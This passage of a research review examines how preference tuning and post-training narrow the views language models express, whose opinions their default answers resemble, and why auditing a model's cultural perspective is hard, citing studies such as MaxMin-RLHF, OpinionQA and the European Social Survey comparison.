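The Borda result comes from a more general problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. This is anything that affects raters' choices but doesn't reach the reward model, such as who the rater is. In their hypothetical example, a company builds a chatbot to help high school students apply to college and asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the company trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

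To put invented numbers on this, suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. The average effect of a mention is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2,

yet it loses the vote by 80 to 20. A comparison records which answer a rater likes better and leaves out how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

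They also found conditions under which the standard method works well. If raters' individual differences are distributed the same way around every answer, the reward does rank answers by average benefit. They would not simply give more weight to strong feelings, because a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The raters' instructions can be hidden context too. For one dataset, Anthropic asked some raters to choose the more helpful answer and others to choose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher in about 4% of cases, but one trained on both sets did so in 25%. The researchers proposed distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of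 scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that raters may have applied different standards. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the rate fell to 13% with one version of the method, with little loss of helpfulness.

Raters who know how their votes are counted may have a reason to vote dishonestly. Under a Borda count, they can sometimes help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival lower than they actually rate it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one rater chosen at random.

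### What a single reward costs a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, looked at what happens to particular groups. If η(u) is group u's share of the raters and p(u) is the share of that group who prefer answer x, the pooled preference is

p = Σ η(u) p(u).

Preference tuning takes the same kind of weighted average as pretraining, with shares of raters in place of shares of text. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the tuned model must fall short of the best model for a group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η(u)), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η(u) is the group's share of the raters. This minimum shortfall grows as the group gets smaller or more distinctive. For groups that are already small, distinctiveness matters more than size, since shrinking a group from 10% of the raters to 5% only raises the second factor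 from 0.90 to 0.95.

They then trained a reward model on the choices of two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4, and measured how often it correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy on the minority's preferences had occurred by the time the majority was twice the minority's size. At 10 to 1, the reward model chose the minority's preferred answer less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

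One remedy is to sort raters into groups by their choices, fit a reward for each group, and keep training the model for whichever group it serves worst. In one test, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 57.5% of the time when judging by the first group's standards and 60% of the time by the second's. When the model was trained with a single reward fitted to the 10-to-1 data, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. The test used only 50 prompts, and its simulated raters fell into two distinct groups, which real raters seldom do.

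In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) examine how badly a single reward can serve people on average, leaving minorities aside. They describe the fitted reward as the preferences of a "mythical user" that best explain everyone's choices. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any model could have achieved to the average benefit of the model the method produces. With a distortion of 3, users could get as little as a third of the average benefit that was possible.

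The distortion depends on a number b, which measures how sharply raters' choices reflect how much they like each answer. If each rater makes one comparison, every method can have a distortion of about b/2 when b is large. RLHF can have a distortion of at least about b, and it can grow exponentially with b when the penalty keeps the model near its starting point. An alternative, Nash learning, stays at about b/2. It trains the model without scores to give answers that raters would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model.

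Nash learning can also handle cycles, where one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x. Any single set of scores has to contradict one of these majorities. Cycles may be hard to avoid, since *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches 100% as the pool of raters grows. When there is a cycle, Nash learning produces a mixture of the three answers. But when one answer beats all the others and no penalty limits how far training can change the model, the model gives that answer every time, even if raters prefer it by only 60 to 40. So a method can be the best available for the average user and still leave out the minority's answer.

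Collecting better data might help more than improving the formula. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is. Developers could then choose openly between serving the average user and protecting the worst-off group. However, the absence of an answer doesn't always mean that an opinion was left out. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that raters may find several answers to a prompt acceptable, even though the usual procedure selects only one.

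### The stage at which answers narrow

The theory of rewards suggests that most of the variety should disappear during preference tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, checked this on Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

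Olmo's reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's diversity during instruction tuning, when it learned to imitate sample answers, and only another 4% during preference tuning. The ordinary chat version lost 38% during instruction tuning and another 23% during preference tuning. Versions trained with reinforcement learning without either of these stages kept 93% on average.

The mixture argument helps explain why instruction tuning has a large effect. Instruction tuning uses the same next-word objective as pretraining but trains on a collection of sample answers, so the model moves towards the frequencies in that collection. For Olmo's reasoning version, two other language models had written all the samples. The chat version learned from more varied sources and recovered some of the lost diversity, although its training also differed in other ways. On PRISM, a set of conversations about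 contested values, the reasoning version lost 78% of its diversity.

Not all of this decline in variety is bad. On one set of programming problems, more than half of it came from the model giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues also measured only how much answers varied, and a model's answers can vary widely without resembling those of any human population.

### Comparing the spread with real people's answers

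*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared models with people on 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey, covering 12 countries and six questions. For each pair, the model read a description of about 60 words giving the respondent's age, sex, country, religion and broad values, then answered the question as that person by choosing a number. The prompts weren't neutral, so the study tested whether the model's answers preserve differences between people when it is given details about them.

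Ziaei's main measure, dispersion retention, is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the real answers, calculated for each question in each country and then averaged. A value of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as the real ones, and a value of 0.5 means they have half the standard deviation, or a quarter of the variance.

The table follows Llama 3.1 70B through the stages that turned it into an assistant called Tulu 3. "Western" covers Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. "Other" covers Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

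| Stage | Exact answers correct | Dispersion retention, all | Western | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-tuned model, trained further on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

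Instruction tuning halved the spread of answers and barely improved accuracy. Preference tuning then restored a little of the spread, although the reward arithmetic suggests it should have reduced it further. That arithmetic applies when raters compare the answers in question, and Tulu's raters were presumably not comparing answers to survey questions.

A gap between the two groups of countries also appeared at instruction tuning and widened when Ziaei trained the model on real survey answers. That model was the most accurate of the 16 in the study, often because it gave the most common answer, but it kept only 11% of the spread of answers for Nigeria and 16% for Ethiopia, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries. The gap was small or absent in Qwen 3.5 9B, the one family of smaller models Ziaei tested, so it isn't inevitable.

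The most extreme case was a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o showed no spread on it either. The average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Few people would want a chatbot's advice on domestic violence to follow Kenyan survey results, but a researcher who used the model to plan a campaign against it would conclude that there was nobody to persuade. (Which values the default answers favour more generally is a separate matter.)

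The base model also represents people imperfectly. Its dispersion retention of 1.22 means that its answers were more spread out than people's. Always guessing each question's most common answer would score 52.6%, and the base model scored lower, so some of its extra spread must be noise. Still, the overall distribution of its answers was closer to the human one than any other model's in the study.

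A value of 1 is also too much to expect from a model that gives one best guess per description, because people with the same description often disagree. Ziaei estimated that an ideal guesser would keep about 31% of the spread on average. The survey-trained model kept much more of the spread than the ideal guesser would in all the Western countries, but less in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. In those three countries, its guesses missed differences that the descriptions could have predicted. The study was also limited to six questions and English prompts.

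### Can the lost spread be restored?

Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, barely widened the range of answers from Ziaei's most accurate model. At 0 a model always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it draws from its own probabilities unchanged. Ziaei ran the main tests at 0, which might have exaggerated the narrowing, and then repeated them on two survey-trained models at settings up to 1. For the most accurate model, this changed 3.7% of the answers and raised dispersion retention from 0.50 to 0.51. The narrowness was therefore in the model's probabilities and not just in how it picked from them.

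Ziaei didn't test temperatures above 1. In the earlier example, where tuning turned 60% into 98%, a temperature of 10 would exactly undo the change, but that only works for one-word answers. Slocum and colleagues found that the quality of longer text drops rapidly above 1, and at 1.4 one of their models produced strings of non-words.

Other quick fixes did not restore the right amount of spread. When Ziaei passed 5% of the questions to a different model that had no survey training, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. Asking GPT-4o for the probability of each answer, then sampling from those probabilities, brought back the missing variety on the question about wife-beating. But average dispersion retention overshot to 1.34, and accuracy fell by 12 points.

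Further training can help or hurt, depending on how it scores answers. When Ziaei rewarded Qwen for each answer according to its popularity among real respondents in the same country, dispersion retention fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Suppose 65% of people say yes and the reward for an answer equals its popularity. A model that always answers yes gets an average reward of 0.65, while one that matches the population gets 0.65² + 0.35², or about 0.55. The reward is therefore highest when the model always gives the majority answer, whereas next-word prediction loss is lowest when the model matches the true frequencies.

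In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to match the full spread of Americans' answers to opinion questions. On questions it hadn't seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Without that training, using the best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the public's answers to every question in advance. So post-training doesn't have to erase disagreement if developers have data on how people disagree and train the model to match it. However, Jo's opinion data came from one country, and such training can have unexpected side effects. Another version of the model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost its creative abilities.

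## Whose views do today's models express by default?

Most chatbots' default answers to questions about values are closest to those of secular, well-educated people in rich Western countries. Researchers found this in 2023 and again in models released in 2026, although the differences between groups are often small.

### The first measurements

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public. Their dataset, OpinionQA, consists of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it, both among all respondents and within each of 60 demographic groups.

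Their measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of probability you would have to move, multiplied by how far you would have to move it, to turn one spread into the other. For a question with N answers in order,

similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

and a model's score is the average over all questions. Suppose everyone picks the first of four answers, "a great deal". A model that always picks the second, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always picks the fourth, "not at all", scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the answers would treat these two models as equally wrong.

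On most topics, the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change. Tuning on human feedback shifted the models' closest match towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The base model davinci scored 0.792 with moderates, 0.774 with liberals and 0.773 with conservatives. The tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.705 with moderates, 0.721 with liberals and 0.683 with conservatives, so it was less like all three groups, but liberals had replaced moderates as its closest match. It also tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Even the generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion. All nine models matched people over 65, widowed people and Mormons poorly.

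In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. They tested one Anthropic model and scored its similarity to each country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's spread of answers and the country's. This distance depends on how far each spread is from the average of the two, and it ignores the order of the answers.

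The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could differ widely even from those. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of survey respondents in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of preference tuning did not strongly affect which countries the model resembled, so the shift that Santurkar and colleagues saw may not be general.

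### What 15,000 people chose, and what 21 models wrote

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans, rather than multiple-choice questions, which people rarely give a chatbot. For each of 60 prompts, they prepared a balanced answer and two that leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension. In 70% of the sets, that dimension was one of the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map (traditional to secular-rational values, or survival to self-expression values). In the paper's example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that wishes them strength from their faith, while others would prefer to hear that healing takes time.

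The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts in a local language and chose between the three prepared answers and an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. The main analysis excluded choices of Llama's answer and averaged the rest to give each person a score on each axis. In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced midpoint, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four quadrants.

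The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or self-expressive than the balanced answer that people had seen. On the prepared answers, whose leanings the researchers already knew, GPT-4o was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and axis. In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. Their scores matched only 41% of human preference scores.

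Zhang and colleagues calculated the 41% by taking the lowest model score on each axis and counting the people who scored at least that high on both, so it is not the share of people who like the models' answers. The other 59% preferred answers that were, on at least one axis, more traditional or more survival-minded than those of any model. The method can overstate how well the models match people, because it counts a person who is far more secular than every model as a match.

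Some of the variety among people must be noise. Each person saw about 14 prompts across the two axes, or roughly seven per axis if the researchers divided them evenly. Someone who picked at random from the prepared answers would typically land about 0.15 from the midpoint, so the true share of people outside the models' range could be somewhat higher or lower than 59%. But chance doesn't explain why 21 models from different developers all landed in the same corner. The models were also able to write other answers, since simply asking them for diverse values produced many more traditional ones.

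### Asking in another language

The skew was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. This is what we would expect if the language of a prompt is a cue about who is writing, but other studies have found that translating a prompt doesn't reliably bring a model closer to the language's speakers. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers still resembled those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans more than those of Russians. Atari's team compared a model with national averages from 94,278 people in 65 nations, according to IT Brief Australia. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the results were largely unchanged when the team later repeated the analysis in Spanish and with newer models.

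Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages. They measured the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the answers of people interviewed in that language. On most questions the gap can't reach 0, because a single answer can't match a divided population. Switching from English to the local language widened the average gap from 0.337 to 0.341 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.309 to 0.319 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap narrowed only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.359 to 0.348.

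Hindi may have made more difference in the five-country study because the models there wrote freely, whereas these models chose from fixed options. Prompting in another language does not necessarily move a model's answers towards the views of that language's speakers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the prompt's language changes a model's political stance, but that the difference between the same two languages can narrow or reverse from one topic to the next. When the study grouped languages by the stances they produced, the groups matched a well-known division of the world into civilisations little better than chance. The median agreement was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

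### Does the skew persist in models released in 2026?

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, provide the most detailed recent evidence. They compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose this survey partly because models have probably seen the World Values Survey's questions and results during training. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and took its most common answer. For each question, a person's similarity to a model is

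1 − (steps between their answers) / (number of possible answers).

On a five-point question, being one step apart therefore lowers the score by 0.2. The table shows some of the differences between groups, averaged over the ten models, and how many steps each would equal if every question had five points.

| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Difference in score | Steps on a five-point question |
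|---|---|---|---|
| People in Sweden | People in Bulgaria | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

So the skew persists, and it also exists within Europe. Richer, better-educated and less religious people had views closer to the models', as did people in white-collar jobs. These differences are small, though, and two people from the same group could easily differ more from each other. Some results also don't fit a skew toward urban professionals. People on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than city dwellers were, and people who spent the least time online were closer than average.

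Sweden and Bulgaria differ in wealth, religion and education, so Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents to give each country a similar social make-up. This barely reduced the differences between countries. The choice of questions mattered more. For most of the models, country explained much less of the variation in how closely respondents' answers matched the model's when only the 21 questions about general personal values were used. The full set also asked about practical and political matters, and the researchers suggest that it may capture a country's political climate and media as well as its deeper values.

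The overall scores, which ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, are a poor guide to which developer's model best represents Europeans. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale. A model that always answers 3 on a five-point question cannot score below 0.6 whatever people think, while one that always answers 1 can score as low as 0.2. The researchers also dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered. Many of these were on controversial subjects, where the disagreement might have been greatest.

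Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism* (2026) reports a similar result for religion. The study it describes covered 14 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and found that they favoured agnosticism and often left religious perspectives out of their answers to ethical dilemmas.

Some of the views models express by default don't resemble those of a Western population, or of any population. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models scored below a reference sample of 5,171 people on all four beliefs, although Claude Opus 5 came close to the human average on the first three. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human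 range for good, safe and alive, while the post-trained version scored below it on all three. This suggests that post-training can make a model describe the world more bleakly, though the comparison covers only one pair of models.

Models also differ in how readily they take a side. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models wrote texts on 107 issues from the Swedish election. GPT's texts were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 issues, while Grok's mostly supported the proposition on 50 and DeepSeek's on 38. The propositions pointed in different political directions, so this is a tendency to agree rather than a left or right lean. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found some differences in the views models express. Of their eight models, only the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism.

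None of these studies repeats the five-country comparison on newer models, so they don't show whether the 41% has risen or fallen. The measured size of any skew also depends on how researchers ask. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the role or topic in a question could move scores by more than a fifth of the scale, though the ranking of models stayed fairly stable.

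### From "resembles these people" to "speaks for them"

Such results don't establish that chatbots speak for Swedes and not for Bulgarians, because a model can differ considerably even from the country it is closest to. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested was close to the United States overall but almost never chose an answer that two in five Americans gave. A national average is also a poor guide to any particular Swede's views. In the European study, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's similarity to a model, so most of the variation was among people in the same country.

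A model can even score high on similarity by always picking the midpoint. The midpoint is never very far from anyone's answer, so the model can score well with groups that disagree strongly with each other without being a good representative of them all.

The five-country survey comes closer to measuring whether a model serves people, because it asked which answer they would prefer from a chatbot, and this can differ from what they believe. A religious person might want a secular answer to a question about tax, and an atheist might want help writing a prayer for a relative's funeral. But people have not authorised a model to represent them just because it shares their views or gives answers they prefer. Bulgarians have no less control over GPT-5.5 than Swedes do, though they may lack a default that suits them.

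### Should the default mirror the population?

A skew is an error only if the default ought to match the population. Santurkar and colleagues did not assume that it should. They presented their measure as a probe and warned developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, because matching some groups would mean matching racist views, and no single default can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Wedgwood and colleagues likewise take no position on whether moving closer to a country's answers is good. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluation should describe a model's values without declaring what they ought to be. So the surveys can measure how far a default is from a population, but a developer needs a separate argument for closing the distance.

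Developers have good reasons not to close the gap between a model's views and the public's on some questions. One item in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether men make better business executives than women. Suppose most people in a country say yes, and a woman there asks a chatbot whether to apply for a promotion. An answer reflecting her neighbours' opinions would be bad advice. Wightman and colleagues suspect that such questions explain part of the distance between models and religious respondents, since most of the models either refused to answer questions about gender equality and same-sex couples or supported equal rights. A developer can defend that as a deliberate choice. Anthropic, for example, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for some of the written principles it used to train the model tested on GlobalOpinionQA.

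But this defence covers much less than the whole skew. Equal rights don't require a chatbot to comfort a grieving believer in secular terms, and mentioning faith would leave nobody else worse off. They also don't explain a 99% approval rating for a president. If post-training made Llama's picture of the world bleaker, that was probably a side effect, because it is hard to see why Meta would have wanted it. The surveys combine all of this into one score, so a developer who cites gender equality to justify the total is also excusing habits that nobody chose.

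A developer in an authoritarian state could also describe a preference for obedience as a choice of values. To rule that out, the defence must include reasons that people can examine and dispute, for each kind of question where the default differs from their views. The defence is strongest where a different answer would harm someone else, as with the woman seeking promotion, and weakest where the answer mainly concerns the user's own life.

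Developers could try to avoid the problem by having the model take no side, as GPT mostly did on the Swedish issues. That may well be the best default for a disputed election question. It works less well for religion, because advice that leaves God out of a moral dilemma is close to what a secular adviser would give, so a believer has reason to see it as taking a side.

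## Why is it hard to audit whose perspective a model carries?

A developer can defend its default answers topic by topic only if somebody can find out whose views those answers reflect. An auditor, who might be a regulator, an outside researcher or one of the developer's own staff, can examine the training data or the model's answers. But most developers keep the data secret, and the answers can change with small details of the question.

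### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information that they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and others became stricter, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to share. Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, reports in its summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

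Scores were lowest, averaging 9.2, for the 34 indicators about what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3. Companies that let anyone download their models weren't necessarily open about how they made them. DeepSeek scored 32 overall and Alibaba 26. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do.

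A developer could get full marks on every indicator without an auditor learning whose perspective its model carries. Twenty of the indicators concern data, including the five largest sources of each type and the mix of languages and subjects. One covers where the paid workers who produce new data live, but none covers the class, religion, age or region of the people who wrote the rest. Most developers couldn't supply this information, because web pages rarely record it. Language is a poor substitute, since a page in English may have been written in Lagos or Leeds, or generated by another language model.

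### Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's three tests

Without the data, auditors mostly survey the model. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three assumptions behind this practice: that a model's cultural leaning is stable, that its leaning on a few issues predicts the rest, and that a prompt can reliably make it answer as a member of a given culture. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In nearly all the tests, they set the temperature to 0 to minimise randomness and ran every query three times.

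To test stability, the researchers took 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with human answers from 15 countries, and changed only how they were presented. They listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and asked for either the option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and changing the order or format often moved a model's answers by more than that. One step on a four-option question is 0.33, so a shift of 0.114 requires only about a third of the answers to move one step in the same direction. Two auditors who used the same questions with different layouts could therefore find that the same model appears to match two different cultures.

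Khan and colleagues also tested models on a decision, since their choices might be steadier than their stated opinions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, for each of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. The models then judged 600 pairs of letters. The researchers varied whether a model compared the two letters or rated each separately, whether it gave reasons first, how many points the scale had, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Of the 24 combinations of change and dimension, 14 produced a statistically significant shift. Asking for reasons had both the largest effect (0.77, for long-term against short-term outlook) and the smallest (0.015, for attitudes to hierarchy). Some of these changes might reasonably affect a judgment, since a career coach may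 read a letter differently from a hiring manager, but the order of the options shouldn't affect an opinion.

For the second assumption, the models answered Hofstede's 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries, 13 countries per model. An algorithm grouped the countries using all six dimensions, then using every smaller set of dimensions. Groups based on one or two dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. Agreement rose above 0.8 (where 1 is a perfect match) as the sets grew, partly because larger sets share most of their data with the full one. Real survey data from the same countries behaved similarly, so for both people and models, resembling a country on a few issues is weak evidence of resembling it on the rest.

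To test steering, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. They then divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between one country and another. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt adapted from earlier research and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using half of the human answers. On this measure, a country's answers were closer on average to another country's than to those of a model told to imitate it. The ratios probably exaggerate the failure, because a country's answer is presumably an average such as 0.45, while a model must choose 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. A real citizen choosing one option per question would also differ from the national average.

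Khan and colleagues also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. That result came from forced choices between two options. When Khan and colleagues offered a neutral option, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison among 11 countries. On a scale without a neutral option, it again favoured some countries. Neither result establishes how the model would allocate aid. It may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer, and a forced choice can produce a ranking from negligible differences.

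Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register the methods of their survey audits in advance, so that nobody can pick the layout that gives the most striking result, and that others then try to refute the findings.

### When noise exceeds the differences between models

The instability matters more for some conclusions than for others. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models, most of them small, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They repeated each question with one fixed prompt, then asked it under 30 different opening instructions in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question they calculated

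noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across prompts) / spread across models.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

Yet every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place was in the self-expression half of the map. The two findings are compatible because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models. If all the models lean the same way, those differences are small and even modest noise will exceed them. An audit can therefore be precise enough to show that models share a leaning but not precise enough to show which model leans furthest.

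Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place two of the models on the cultural map because Llama 3.1 8B never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, never answered the one on national pride. Those questions account for much of the separation between cultures on the map. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also add noise. In an earlier run, they asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, and this became the noisiest of the ten items.

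The clearest way to test an audit is to use it on a model that has been trained on known opinions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on known mixtures of opinions and measured how agreement with a view changed as the mixture changed. In most cases, reversing the order of the answer options reversed the direction of the measured change. An auditor who tried only one order could have concluded that training on an opinion made the model less likely to agree with it.

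Wording seems to matter much less than the order of the options. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) found that four families of models gave the same answer to an opinion question in 93% of variants when only synonyms changed, 89% when the instruction was paraphrased, and 33% when the options were reordered. On factual questions, reordering the options reduced the figure to 49%. That is surprisingly low for questions with a correct answer, so the scoring may have overstated the effect of order. Adding or removing an option can also matter. In an example from Johnson, a model asked about family gives "very important" a probability of 84%, but only 75% after the researcher deletes "not at all important", an option it hardly ever chose.

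### Can auditors correct for this?

One remedy is to ask each question several times with the options in different positions. In *DiSCo* (2026), four rotations brought most letters' share of the choices to within 5 percentage points of an even 25%, and the main results were stable from one rotation to the next. But averaging across rotations can hide that a model has no opinion. If it always picks the first option, each answer averages 25%, the same result an evenly divided population would give. So auditors need to publish the variation between rotations as well as the average.

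Newer models may also be less sensitive. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, found that reversing the options changed the average score across recent models by only 0.03, although shifts in opposite directions could partly cancel out. Scores under the two orders correlated at 0.93, so the models kept roughly the same ranking. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' descriptions of their own values varied moderately with the prompt, while their choices between actions were very stable. The cover-letter results were different, so decisions aren't always a steadier measure than opinions.

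Broad findings are the most robust. The main result of *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), a study of 90 societies, is that models understate how much societies differ. This result held for every combination of model and prompt tested.

### Asking for percentages

Another remedy is to ask the model for a verbalised distribution, where it writes a percentage for every option, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%", instead of choosing one. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this with two other methods. One reads the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next word, as Santurkar's and Durmus's teams did. The other has the model write a string of 30 simulated answers.

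Error here is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the real ones, so 0 is a perfect match. Averaged over American groups, several countries and readers' interest in books, GPT-4's error was 0.229 for stated percentages, 0.278 for simulated answers and 0.550 for next-word probabilities. The next-word method did worse than giving every option the same share, which would have scored 0.363. Similarly, when a prompt gave a biased coin's chance of heads, the models could state that chance correctly, but their next-word probabilities were far off.

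Stated percentages are also steadier when the wording of the question changes. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) cites correlations above 0.96 between the distributions a model gave under different wordings. Stated distributions also include a wider range of answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 requests for a single travel destination produced 2 different places, while one request for a distribution produced 35. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that asking for a distribution was usually more accurate for general-purpose models, but that models trained to simulate human behaviour did better when sampled repeatedly.

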